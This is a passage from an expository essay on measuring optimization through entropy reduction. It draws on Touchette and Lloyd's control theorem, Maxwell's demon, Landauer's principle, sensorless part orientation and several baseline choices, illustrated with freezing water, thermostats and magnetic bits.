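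Suppose the ear cups alone cut the sound pressure at each moment to a tenth of what it was, a reduction of 20 decibels. Dividing a continuous quantity by ten lowers its entropy by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whatever its distribution. A loudspeaker that plays a fixed sound can shift the pressure but can't make it more predictable, so the blind maximum is 3.3 bits. If the active system removes another 20 decibels of noise, the entropy falls by a further 3.3 bits, and the headphones need at least that much information about the pressure at that moment. The passive contribution is unusually easy to measure here, because the wearer can switch the noise cancelling off.

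How much the microphone's information lowers the entropy depends on how the headphones use it. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that subtracts a noisy reading from the quantity it is meant to keep near zero. If the errors in the reading are as large as the quantity itself, the reading supplies half a bit of information. But subtracting the whole reading leaves the entropy unchanged, because it replaces the original fluctuations with the sensor's errors. Subtracting half of the reading lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

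### Systems that need information to stay as they are

A system's own contribution can also be negative. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow rapidly, so the entropy rises unless a controller counteracts this growth. Touchette and Lloyd use the example of the logistic map, in which a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step to rx(1 − x). Whenever x comes close to a target, the controller makes small changes to r to keep it nearby.

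At one of their settings, where r is about 3.78, an interval of possible values becomes about 1.5 times as wide at each step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. No blind adjustment can prevent this, so the blind maximum is about −0.59 bits, and the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step to keep the entropy constant. To confine x to a given interval, the controller has to measure x to within about two-thirds of the interval's width.

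The controller never beat this limit in simulations of about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets, which required between 0.25 and 0.79 bits per step. It came close with a sensor that rounded x to the nearest mark on a scale, but did clearly worse with one that added random errors, for much the same reason as the headphones that subtract too much.

Control theorists proved a more exacting result for linear systems in several versions around the year 2000. It is called the data-rate theorem, and it gives the number of bits per step that a sensor must send to a controller to keep a system from running away. A linear system has a number of modes, or independent ways of moving, and at each step the system multiplies its displacement in each mode by a fixed factor λ. The required rate is at least

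R = the sum of log₂|λ| over the modes with |λ| greater than 1.

A single mode with a factor of 2 shows why. If we know the displacement to within one centimetre, one step later we know it only to within two. With one bit, the controller can identify which half of this range the system is in and shift that half back to where the original centimetre was. With less than one bit per step on average, the uncertainty grows without limit. If the factor is ½, the uncertainty shrinks by itself and the controller needs no information, as with the ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley.

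Suppose a system has three modes, with factors of 2, 1.5 and ½. The data-rate theorem requires 1 bit per step for the first and 0.58 for the second, or 1.58 in all. The third mode loses 1 bit of entropy per step without help, but this doesn't reduce the 1.58 bits that the other two require.

Subtracting the system's contribution to its *total* entropy gives a different answer. Without control, this system gains 1 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits per step, so by Touchette and Lloyd's theorem a controller needs only 0.58 bits of information to keep the total constant. Both theorems are correct, but the total can stay constant while one mode spreads without limit and another collapses to a point. Certainty about one variable may not compensate for uncertainty about another, just as a pilot who is losing track of the angle of the wings isn't helped by knowing the cabin temperature more precisely.

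In freezing and similar processes, a large, spontaneous loss of entropy in one part of a system can hide informed control of another part. Suppose someone adds a computer-controlled switch to a tray of freezing water. The water loses so much entropy that they can't detect the switch's effect in the total, but they can detect a single bit if they measure the switch separately.

### Continuous time

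The theorem assumes that the controller measures the system once and then acts once, but water freezes continuously, and a thermostat keeps measuring a room while heating it. Touchette and Lloyd explain why the theorem can't be extended to such cases by dividing time into short intervals, applying the inequality to each, and letting the intervals shrink.

One problem is that the information doesn't shrink with the interval. A thermometer that supplies 5 bits about a room's temperature does so whether the next reading is an hour or a millisecond away. The room's entropy hardly changes over a millisecond, so the rate of entropy reduction that the theorem would permit tends to infinity as the interval shrinks.

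A more serious problem is that blind controllers no longer count as blind under the original definition. Suppose somebody tosses a coin every hour to decide whether a heater runs for the next hour. The heater has no thermometer, and the coin doesn't depend on the temperature. But half an hour after a toss, the room is likely to be warmer if the heater is on. The heater's state and the room's temperature now have positive mutual information because the heater has affected the room, even though nothing has measured the temperature.

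Touchette and Lloyd repair the theorem by assuming that we know everything the controller has done up to now, and counting only what its present state adds. For a short interval starting at time t, the inequality becomes

ΔH(t) ≤ ΔH(blind)(t) + I(X(t); C(t) | earlier settings),

where the entropies are also conditional on the earlier settings. Dividing by the length of the interval and letting it shrink gives a relation between rates, if the limit exists. The heater now comes out as blind again, because someone who knows its whole history learns nothing more about the temperature from its present setting. A thermostat does not. If someone opens a window and the heater comes on sooner than its history would suggest, we learn that the room has cooled.

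*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) describes the same principle for a controller that acts repeatedly. Each measurement can lower the entropy by at most the information it adds to what earlier actions revealed. For example, reading the same switch twice supplies 1 bit in total, not 2. Cao and Feito regarded the continuous case as open, partly because the entropy of a continuous quantity isn't simply the limit of the entropy of its discrete approximations.

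The repair also changes whose uncertainty the theorem measures. In the one-step version, entropy reduction means that the outcome becomes more predictable for everybody. Touchette and Lloyd insist that it isn't enough for control if the system is predictable only to someone who knows the controller's state. The continuous version measures the uncertainty of someone who has a complete record of the controller's past settings. Using this version to infer information from behaviour therefore requires that record as well as a record of the system.

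Even a complete temperature record may not be enough to determine how much to subtract. Touchette considers a thermostat that moves a room's temperature x towards a target x* at the rate α(x* − x). He points out that even with a perfect thermometer, the entropy falls only at a rate proportional to α, because the heater can't respond any faster. A cup of tea left on a table cools according to the same equation, with room temperature as the target. The blind term accounts for the tea's whole fall in entropy. If the room would hold its temperature with the heating and cooling switched off, the thermostat's blind term is zero, and the entire fall requires information. The two temperature curves can be identical, so working out what to subtract requires knowing what would happen if the thermostat were disconnected.

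## The view that only reduction which uses information counts

We could trace where the entropy goes instead of working out a baseline to subtract. A cooling cup of tea loses entropy by warming the air. If a controller that uses information removes entropy in some other way, we could count only the entropy removed that way.

### Keeping account of lost entropy

The entropy of one thing can fall only if something else changes. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining two subsystems, X and Y. Y may start in any of four states but always ends in the first, while X stays the same. This would destroy 2 bits of entropy, but Liouville's theorem, a basic result in mechanics, forbids states from merging in this way.

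The springs in the box of switches appear to do this. They can do it because a falling switch gives off heat, which leaves the molecules of the box and the air in different states depending on which switches fell.

Touchette and Lloyd express the point as an equation in their 2000 paper, following earlier work by Lloyd. X is the system, B is everything else it interacts with, and a prime marks the state afterwards.

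1. The system and everything else together are closed, so their joint entropy stays the same: H(X,B) = H(X′,B′).
2. A joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies minus the mutual information, so H(X,B) = H(X) + H(B) − I(X;B), and likewise afterwards.
3. Substituting this into the first equation and rearranging gives

H(X) − H(X′) = [H(B′) − H(B)] + I(X;B) − I(X′;B′).

The system's entropy reduction equals the entropy gained by everything else, plus the correlation between the two beforehand, minus the correlation afterwards.

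For the panel that flips the second switch whenever the first is up, the correlation is 1 bit before and after, so the two terms cancel and the entropy stays the same. The fully wired panel starts with 2 bits of correlation and ends with none, because both switches end up down whatever the panel's setting, so the entropy falls by 2 bits.

When water freezes at −10 °C, the main term is the entropy the air gains. If the water and air start out independent, the only other term is the correlation that freezing creates, 0.14 bits per molecule.

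### Maxwell's demon and three ways to lose a bit

James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a hole in a partition between two boxes of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one box gets hotter and the other colder, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics. William Thomson named it Maxwell's demon. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box with a single particle and a barrier down the middle. The particle is equally likely to be in either half, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which half it is in.

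Daniel C distinguishes three ways for an agent to lower the entropy of something without breaking the laws of physics. It can dump heat into the environment, absorb the entropy into its own memory, or use up mutual information it already has. Szilard's box can illustrate all three.

To dump heat, the demon removes the barrier and slowly pushes a piston in from the right to the middle. The particle ends up in the left half without the demon having to look. The work of pushing the piston leaves as kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and raises the entropy of the surroundings by 1 bit.

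A demon with a blank memory can ensure that the particle is on the left without releasing heat. It leaves the barrier in place, checks which half contains the particle, and records the result. If the particle is on the right, the demon turns the box around. The particle is now certain to be on the left, but the memory holds one of two equally likely records, so the memory's entropy has risen from zero to 1 bit.

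Another demon might have recorded yesterday which side of the box the particle was on. It turns the box around if it recorded the right side, and no entropy increases anywhere. The memory has 1 bit of entropy both before and after, but the particle is now on the left in either case, so the demon has used up the mutual information between its memory and the particle's position.

| What the demon does | Particle's entropy reduction (bits) | Entropy gained elsewhere (bits) | Correlation before (bits) | Correlation after (bits) |
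|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a piston without looking | 1 | 1, in the surroundings | 0 | 0 |
| Looks, and turns the box if necessary | 1 | 1, in its memory | 0 | 0 |
| Turns the box according to an old record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks and does nothing | 0 | 1, in its memory | 0 | 1 |

Measuring a system and then acting on the record has the same overall effect as doing both in a single step. Whether a demon absorbs entropy into its memory or uses up mutual information therefore depends only on whether we start the analysis before or after it measures the system.

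A demon can't keep reducing a system's entropy forever, because its memory fills up. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) write the demon's two steps in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* as (0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0), where the first entry is its memory and the second is the system. Both steps are reversible because a copy of x always remains. Resetting the memory as well, (x, 0) → (0, 0), would destroy the last copy, so the demon has to move the information somewhere else to clear its memory.

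Landauer's principle, as Bennett states it in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, is that erasing a bit or merging two paths of a computation must increase entropy elsewhere in the apparatus or its environment. Logically reversible operations can in principle avoid this increase. If the entropy leaves as heat, erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2, the same as pushing the piston. Szilard had attributed the demon's unavoidable entropy increase to measurement, but Bennett attributed it to clearing the memory for the next cycle.

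Memory devices also hold very little entropy compared with ordinary matter. Lloyd (1989) argued in *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy* that a demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings, without raising it elsewhere, by the maximum entropy of its recording device minus the device's initial entropy. He concluded that a demon with human-scale devices could reduce the entropy of a gas only negligibly. A blank one-terabyte drive could absorb 8 × 10¹² bits, about the entropy a gram of water loses when it cools by five billionths of a degree.

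### How much work a bit can buy

Szilard's demon can also use its bit to do work. Once it knows which half the particle is in, it can let the particle push the barrier to the far end of the box. The particle draws heat from its surroundings as it pushes, and does kT ln 2 of work. Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, give a general limit for a system in contact with surroundings at a single temperature T:

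W ≤ −ΔF + kT I.

W is the average work extracted, and I is the mutual information from the measurement, in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). ΔF is the change in the free energy F, which is the system's energy minus T times its entropy. Without a measurement, I is zero and the inequality becomes the ordinary second law. The inequality has much the same form as Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, with one term for what is possible without measurement and another that allows a fixed additional amount per bit.

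A demon with an unreliable sensor can still reach the limit. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gets 0.53 bits about the particle's position. It can't let the barrier move all the way to the end of the box, because when the sensor is wrong, the barrier would have to compress the particle into zero volume. It does best by stopping the barrier when the side where it expects the particle fills 90% of the box. The average work it extracts is then 0.53 kT ln 2.

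Sagawa and Ueda also describe an experiment with a particle 300 nanometres across, which jiggled around a circle in water. Electric fields made its path resemble a spiral staircase. A camera checked its position every 40 milliseconds, and if the particle happened to jump far enough up, a computer switched the fields to stop it falling back. When the computer responded within 1.1 milliseconds, the particle climbed. It gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the switching supplied as work, which was 28% of what the information allowed. When the delay was longer than the roughly 10 milliseconds the particle took to settle, it went down the staircase because the camera's information was out of date.

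The limit first appeared in Sagawa and Ueda's *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control* (2007). *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) points out that their analysis assumes feedback acts only through unitary, and so reversible, quantum evolution. It derives work limits without that assumption.

More information doesn't always mean more work. *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that repeatedly act on an environment and observe the result. Such an agent gains work by taking in symbols it can predict and putting out symbols that are random given its memory. If its actions don't affect what it observes next, it gains the most work by predicting as well as possible and forgetting what it did. But if they do, predicting well may require remembering its actions, which makes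 them less random given its memory and so reduces the work. The most efficient agent may therefore have to predict less well than it could.

### Counting only what information does

These distinctions suggest that we could exclude the crystal by counting an entropy reduction as optimization only to the extent that it uses information. Freezing water only dumps heat, whereas a demon absorbs entropy into its memory or uses up mutual information. Under this rule, the wired panel scores 2 bits, and the springs and the tray score zero. Daniel C doesn't draw this conclusion, since he treats dumping heat as one of the ways an agent can optimize.

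The rule needs care because real water isn't independent of the air around it. Their molecules have been colliding for as long as the tray has been outside, so strictly speaking they share mutual information before the water freezes. To exclude the tray, we have to say that this correlation makes no difference to the freezing. Whether the surface of a growing crystal also senses the molecules that reach it is a separate question.

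In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a test for whether a system uses information to keep its entropy low. They scramble the correlation between the system and its environment, leave everything else alone, and compare the system's later entropy with what it would have been without the scrambling. They are interested in how things keep themselves in a low-entropy state, as organisms do. For example, birds that hide food remember where they put it, so if we moved each bird to another bird's forest, many would starve. Swapping rocks between fields would not make them crumble any faster.

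Kolchinsky and Wolpert expect hurricanes to survive such a swap too, as long as each one still has warm sea below and cool air above. They also class convection cells as passive structures, which appear whenever the conditions are right. Water would likewise still freeze if we swapped trays of it between equally cold gardens, even though the swap would destroy any correlation between the water's molecules and the air.

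The test also separates information that a system uses from information that it merely has. In one model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places, and 1.37 bits would be just as useful. Scrambling all the information raises the agent's later entropy by 22.1 bits, largely because the agent then often starves.

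That last figure makes it harder to count bits. The agent has 2.32 bits of information, uses 1.37, and has 22.1 bits less entropy as a result. Any of these three figures could be taken as the amount of reduction that "uses information".

### The thermostat objection

The same difficulty is much greater for ordinary machines. Suppose a kitchen freezer takes two hours to freeze a mole of water, and its thermostat decides once a minute whether to run the compressor. The thermostat makes 120 decisions, so it can't use more than 120 bits. It probably uses far fewer, since the temperature changes slowly and most of the decisions are predictable. Freezing lowers the water's entropy by about 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits.

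So at most one part in 10²² of the freezer's entropy reduction can have come from using information. Nearly all the rest leaves as heat, as it does from a tray outdoors. Sagawa and Ueda's limit for systems in contact with two temperatures leads to a similar comparison. An ideal freezer at −18 °C in a kitchen at 20 °C needs about 900 joules of work to remove the heat that a mole of water gives off as it freezes, and 120 bits could save at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of that. The thermostat also isn't a demon in their sense, because it responds to an average over countless molecules and not to individual thermal fluctuations.

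People also release heat when they create order. A builder gives off at least 100 watts, which carries away about 3 × 10²² bits of entropy every second, whereas arranging all 10,000 bricks of a house removes about a million bits. Even Maxwell's demon releases heat if it has to keep clearing its memory. If a crystal's entropy reduction doesn't count because the crystal releases heat, then nearly everything that agents do seems not to count either.

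The usual defence is that information selects *which* state results, and doesn't determine how much entropy leaves. We can make this precise by dividing the freezer's entropy into two parts. M is its temperature to the nearest degree, and X is its complete state, which includes M:

H(X) = H(M) + H(X|M).

Suppose that without a thermostat, the freezer could end up at any of sixteen equally likely temperatures, depending on the weather and how often people open the door. H(M) would then be 4 bits. If the thermostat keeps the freezer to two equally likely temperatures, H(M) is 1 bit, so information accounts for 3 bits of the reduction. Exporting heat reduces the second term, which is the enormous uncertainty about the molecules at a given temperature.

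This defence answers part of the objection well. Heat export isn't evidence that a system lacks an agent, since a car produces exhaust even when someone is steering it. The defence also ranks the examples sensibly, giving the builders about a million bits for the arrangement of the bricks, the thermostat a few, and the tray none.

However, it doesn't work if selecting a state just means that M ends up in a narrow range. A bucket of melting ice has no sensor, yet it stays at 0 °C in a warm or hot room until the ice runs out. We have to check whether the result depends on information, for instance by disconnecting the thermostat.

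"Selects" is also ambiguous. Someone who turns a freezer's dial to −18 selects which state results, as does a chip manufacturer who dips a particular seed crystal into molten silicon, but neither needs any information about the system's starting state. The thermostat does use such information to keep the freezer at the temperature on the dial. If choosing the target counts as selecting, then blind control can count as using information. If it doesn't, defenders of the view have to drop the claim about selecting states and say instead that information is used to correct for differences in starting states or disturbances.

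A further problem is that information sometimes does determine how much entropy leaves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger with a million joules of usable energy in one of two places, and a creature with time to visit only one. One bit tells it where to go, and the least work needed to acquire that bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without the bit, the creature would go to the wrong place half the time and lose half a million joules on average. At room temperature, that is enough energy to remove about 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy. (Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows this, because a creature that always goes to the same place does just as well whenever the food is there.)

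If we shuffled the thermostats' readings among many similar freezers, each compressor would run about as often as before. The temperatures would wander, but nearly all the water would still freeze. So most of the freezer's 10²⁴ bits of entropy reduction don't depend on the thermostat's information, whereas the creature's 10²⁶ bits do depend on its information. The two differ in this way even though the creature and the thermostat both use very little information and get rid of entropy almost entirely as heat.

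The defence therefore justifies the exclusion as a yes-or-no test. We can ask whether scrambling the information would change the outcome, and for the tray it wouldn't. The defence is much less successful as a way to measure the amount of optimization, because we have to decide which variable M to look at and whether to count the information used or the entropy reduction that depended on it. Those two quantities can differ by a factor of 10²⁶.

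### The complexity of a single state

So far entropy has been a property of a probability distribution, which depends on what somebody knows. Ebtekar and Hutter, along with Daniel C, prefer a measure that applies to one state at a time. The algorithmic entropy of a state is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed computer print a coarse-grained description of it. This description identifies which of many small, equal-sized cells contains the system's microstate. (If the cells differ in size, Ebtekar and Hutter add the logarithm of the cell's size.) If a thousand switches are all down, a short program can describe them by printing "down" a thousand times. But if the switches were set by coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than a list of their positions.

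Using algorithmic entropy doesn't exclude the crystal. A short program can describe a perfect, motionless crystal by giving a small repeating unit, the spacing and the number of repeats. A liquid has no such pattern. Real ice is less regular than a perfect crystal, because its molecules vibrate and its hydrogen atoms can be in many different arrangements, even near absolute zero. But the average algorithmic entropy of states drawn from a simply described distribution is very close to the distribution's Shannon entropy, so freezing a typical tray of water still lowers its algorithmic entropy by about 3.8 bits per molecule.

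The observer's role does change. For someone who knew the exact state of every molecule in the tray, the water's Shannon entropy would be zero, but its algorithmic entropy would be just as high as before. Daniel C's explanation is that this person's knowledge must exist physically, in their brain or their notes, and so counts as algorithmic mutual information between them and the water.

Ebtekar and Hutter show that if a system exchanges no heat, its algorithmic entropy can also fall by at most the information that the demon measured, apart from small constants and rare fluctuations. The demon can sometimes save memory by compressing its record. Suppose it has recorded the positions of the particles in a thousand of Szilard's boxes, and they alternate left, right, left, right. Erasing the record bit by bit would release 1,000 kT ln 2 of heat. But the demon can first compress the record reversibly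 into a short program and then erase only the program, an idea that Cao and Feito credit to Wojciech Zurek.

Algorithmic entropy is worse than Shannon entropy at recognizing some kinds of deliberate control. Suppose someone sets a thousand switches, which start in random positions, to match a secret code chosen by coin tosses. For anybody who knows the code, the Shannon entropy falls from 1,000 bits to zero, but the algorithmic entropy hardly changes because the final positions have no shorter description than the original ones. We could correct this by giving the computer the code and counting only the additional program length needed to describe the switches. The score would then depend on a target again, as it does in Wentworth's measure, and we would have to explain why the code is a legitimate target and the tray's final arrangement isn't.

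The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that this hardly matters in physics. Even if translating between two computers took a program of 12 gibibytes, which they consider much larger than any practical case, the two would agree on the entropy of every system to within 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, or about 10¹¹ bits. That discrepancy is negligible for a tray of water that loses 2 × 10²⁴ bits, but it is far larger than the million bits that the builders remove from the bricks. Even a discrepancy of a few hundred bits would hide everything that the thermostat does.

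## Which baseline to subtract

Anyone who measures optimization by subtracting a baseline has to say what would have happened without the optimization. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem uses the blind maximum, the largest entropy reduction that any blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. Subtracting this maximum gives freezing water a score of zero, which is what most people want, but it also gives zero to some processes that involve a lot of information or planning.

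### A button that nobody presses

A demon controls 1,000 magnetic bits, each pointing up or down at random, and can only flip them. It reads every bit and flips those that point up, so they all end up pointing down and the entropy falls by 1,000 bits. Flipping bits without reading them only shuffles the states, so the blind maximum is zero. The theorem therefore implies that the demon has at least 1,000 bits of information, which is exactly how much it has.

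Suppose someone installs a button that applies a strong magnetic field and cools everything until every magnet points down. The demon ignores the button, so it and the magnets behave exactly as before. But a blind controller could press the button and remove all 1,000 bits of entropy, so the blind maximum is now 1,000 bits. The theorem then implies only that the demon has at least zero bits of information.

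A single action like this, which sends every state to the same one, makes the theorem useless for inferring information, because the blind maximum then equals the most entropy the system can have, and no entropy reduction can exceed that. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, interprets the blind maximum as capturing "the entropy-reducing qualities present in the environment itself". This fits the tray of water well, but it fits the magnets less well, because they lose entropy only when somebody presses the button.

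The theorem's proof allows a tighter limit. It treats each action separately, so we can give each action c its own blind maximum B(c) and average these according to how often the controller takes each action:

ΔH ≤ Σ p(c) B(c) + I(X;C).

If the demon never presses the button, the average is zero and we can again infer 1,000 bits of information. If it presses the button on one occasion in a hundred, chosen at random, the average is 10 bits and we can infer at least 990. The true figure is exactly 990, because the demon's action carries no information about the magnets when it presses the button.

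The tighter limit requires a record of how often the controller took each action, so we have to find the controller first. The limit also doesn't help if the controller relies on actions that merge states, as many industrial machines do.

### Orienting parts without looking

Parts often arrive at an assembly line in random orientations and must all leave in the same one. *Geometry and part feeding* (van der Stappen, Berretty and colleagues, 2001) lists some machines that do this without sensors, including vibrating bowls, grippers with parallel jaws, and conveyor belts with fences across them. The problem is to work out, from a description of the part's shape, a sequence of actions that will orient it. Ken Goldberg, one of the co-authors, had earlier proved that every polygonal part can be oriented, up to symmetry, by some sequence of squeezes.

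Two squeezes are enough to align a rectangular block twice as long as it is wide, whatever its starting angle. The block lies flat on a table between the two smooth jaws of a gripper. As the jaws close, the block turns until two of its sides are flush with them. These are the short sides if the block's long axis starts within about 27 degrees of the direction in which the jaws close, and the long sides otherwise. The gripper then opens, turns by 45 degrees and squeezes again. In either case, the long axis is now 45 degrees from the closing direction, so the jaws end up against the long sides.

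| Stage | Possible orientations, to the nearest degree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before squeezing | 180 | 7.5 |
| After the first squeeze | 2, with probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.88 |
| After the second squeeze | 1 | 0 |

(There are 180 orientations and not 360 because the block looks the same after half a turn.)

Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, did something similar by tilting a tray. Their program used a simple model of sliding to plan a sequence of tilts, which an industrial robot then carried out. They report that "sometimes the programs work", and observe that such plans use "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries". With the block, the effect of the first squeeze depends on the block's orientation because of its shape, and no sensor is involved.

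Later work extends the method. Kristek and Shell, in *Orienting Deformable Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, plan for parts that bend and use the bending to help resolve ambiguity about orientation. Moll and Erdmann, in *Manipulation of Pose Distributions*, explicitly minimize entropy. They simulate dropping a part onto a surface, varying the drop height and the surface's shape to find the combination that leaves the least entropy in the part's final position and orientation.

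The two squeezes remove 7.5 bits of entropy, but the gripper makes the same moves whatever the block's initial orientation, so its actions have zero mutual information with that orientation. Subtracting the blind maximum cancels the whole reduction, and the plan scores zero, like the tray of water.

This seems unfair to whoever wrote the plan. If the gripper had turned by 90 degrees instead of 45, both orientations would still have been possible after the second squeeze. Choosing 45 degrees required knowledge of how blocks move between jaws, but the theorem counts only knowledge of how this block was lying. *Proof Explained* lists modelling a system's dynamics as a topic for further work.

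Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, have since measured a form of that knowledge. They assume that, in an environment with n states and m actions, all possible rules for moving between states are equally likely. They prove that seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward gives an observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the rules. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, because before seeing the policy the observer has no reason to expect any of the 4¹⁰ possible policies to be optimal more than any other.

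If we treat a tray of water as having a single action, the formula gives n log₂ 1, or zero, so counting knowledge of the dynamics could exclude ice without automatically excluding planners. But the observer has to know that the policy is optimal and how many actions were available. The result also describes what an observer can learn from a policy, which may differ from what produced the policy.

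However, planning can contribute less than it seems to. *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation*, a thesis that used simulations and real robots, found that long enough sequences of random actions can also bring a part to a determined position. For the rectangular block, about 41% of angles would work for the second squeeze. A gripper that turned by a random angle each time would therefore need 2.4 further squeezes on average instead of one, and would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding within ten. Someone would need a record of the angles to know which way the block ended up facing. With random squeezing as the baseline, the plan would get some credit, but mainly for saving time.

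### Distance from a goal

Another weakness of the blind maximum is that it includes entropy reductions nobody wants. The 2026 fellowship post from Dovetail gives the example of an agent in a place where it rains half the time. The agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one when it's dry. An agent that knows nothing about the weather can succeed at most half the time, but it can make the result certain by staying at home, which always fails. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so it reduces entropy less than one that always stays at home. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore doesn't imply that the successful agent has any information about the weather.

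The post replaces entropy with a loss, the divergence D(goal ‖ result) between a goal distribution and the distribution of results. Wentworth's measure uses the opposite order, D(result ‖ goal), which would be infinite for any agent that sometimes failed when the goal distribution gave success a probability of 1. In the post's order, the loss for such a goal is −log₂ of the agent's probability of success. It is 1 bit for an agent that succeeds half the time, 0.0145 bits for one that succeeds 99% of the time, and infinite for one that always stays at home.

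The post's main theorem implies an inequality of the form

I(X;A) ≥ L(blind) − L(actual) − c √L(actual).

Here X is the state of the world, A is the agent's action, L(actual) is the agent's loss, L(blind) is the smallest loss a blind policy could achieve, and c is a constant that depends on the problem. In a more general version, the baseline policy can use some information about the world, and the inequality concerns only what the agent's actions reveal beyond that information.

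Unlike the blind maximum, L(blind) uses the actual starting distribution. The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that always achieves its goal. Suppose the agent instead picks its actions at random, regardless of the state of the world, but takes each action as often as before. The divergence between the original joint distribution of states and actions and the new one is exactly I(X;A). Turning states and actions into results can't increase a divergence, so the divergence between the two policies' results is at most I(X;A). The original results match the goal, so the new policy's loss is at most I(X;A). The new policy is blind, so the best blind policy's loss is also at most I(X;A).

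Without the correction term, c √L(actual), the inequality would be false for some agents that sometimes fail. Going from 50% to 99% success reduces the loss by 0.985 bits, but an agent can achieve this with a weather forecast that is wrong 1% of the time, which supplies only 0.92 bits of information. The correction is zero if the agent always achieves its goal, but it grows quickly as the loss rises from zero, because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself.

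The post's other main comparison involves a service with six possible faults and five possible repairs. In a simplified version, all six faults are equally likely, each repair fixes two of them, and three of the repairs together fix all six. A blind policy restores the service at most a third of the time, so its loss is at least log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent that always chooses a repair that works must therefore have at least 1.58 bits of information about the fault, and exactly that much is enough if it uses only those three repairs.

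Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives a much lower figure. The agent starts with 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the fault and ends certain that the service is running, so the entropy falls by 2.58 bits. The blind maximum is 2 bits, which a blind policy achieves when the fault is equally likely to be any of the four that its chosen repair *doesn't* fix, because the service then certainly stays down. The theorem therefore implies only that the agent has at least 0.58 bits of information.

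An observer can calculate the new baseline from the frequencies of the faults and the effects of the repairs, without knowing anything about the agent. The calculation starts by giving every action the same probability. It then raises the probability of actions that lead to results the goal requires more often, lowers the others, and repeats. After n rounds with m possible actions, the answer is at most (log₂ m)/n bits above the true minimum. With five repairs, a hundred rounds are enough to get within about 0.02 bits. (Astronomers use essentially the same procedure, the Richardson–Lucy algorithm, to sharpen blurred images.)

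The fellowship post holds the starting distribution fixed, which avoids the problem with Wentworth's average code length, where the blind maximum is always at least as high as what a sighted policy achieves. But the post's baseline still depends on which blind actions are available. If the demon wants all 1,000 magnets to point down, it can achieve this blindly by pressing the button, so L(blind) is zero and we can't infer that the demon has any information. If it wants them to spell out a particular message, the button doesn't help, a blind choice of flips succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and we can infer 1,000 bits. The plan for squeezing blocks still scores zero, because it is blind and achieves its goal every time.

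### What would have happened by default

We could also replace the best blind action with a baseline in which the supposed optimizer does nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does this by taking Yudkowsky's measure and weighting outcomes by a default distribution. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance of happening by default. A commenter on the post considers a robot that tidies a room. If the chance of the room being tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it.

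This baseline works well for the tray of water. Water left out on a cold enough night freezes by default, so ice scores about zero. Someone who keeps the water liquid with a heater gets a positive score.

Some default is necessary, as one commenter's example shows. Suppose we rank "the laws of physics continue to hold" above the vast number of ways they could break. If we weight all these outcomes equally, everything that happens counts as an extraordinary feat of optimization. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* similarly points out that a system can move from a large basin to a small target set without optimizing, if it was more likely to be in the target set anyway. Flint's definition compares the sizes of the two sets, which seems to assume that all states are equally likely.

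Other commenters are uneasy about a measure that depends on somebody's beliefs. They point out that someone who knew everything would not be surprised by anything the robot did. The reply is that the default describes a room without a robot, so learning more about the robot doesn't reduce its score. Learning more about the room can even raise it. If we lower our estimate of the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot to one in a million, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 20, although it does the same work.

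It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests comparing an agent with a reference agent that always takes a "null action" and lets the world run "its default course". The panel on the box of switches has an obvious null action, which is to leave both switches alone. With a kitchen freezer, we could unplug the whole machine. The water would then stay liquid, so the freezer gets credit for the ice. If we instead disconnect only the thermostat and leave the compressor running, the water freezes anyway, so the thermostat gets no credit.

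A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem". Another participant replies that we can set up the same messy room twice, put the robot in only one, and compare the results. This experiment works well once we know what to remove. But if we compare a tray of water outdoors with one in the kitchen, we would attribute the ice to the cold air. To avoid this, we have to decide that the air is part of the background and the robot isn't.

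### Distance from equilibrium

Physics provides a default that doesn't depend on anybody's expectations, because a system left alone in surroundings at a constant temperature T tends towards equilibrium with them. The distance from equilibrium has a simple connection with free energy:

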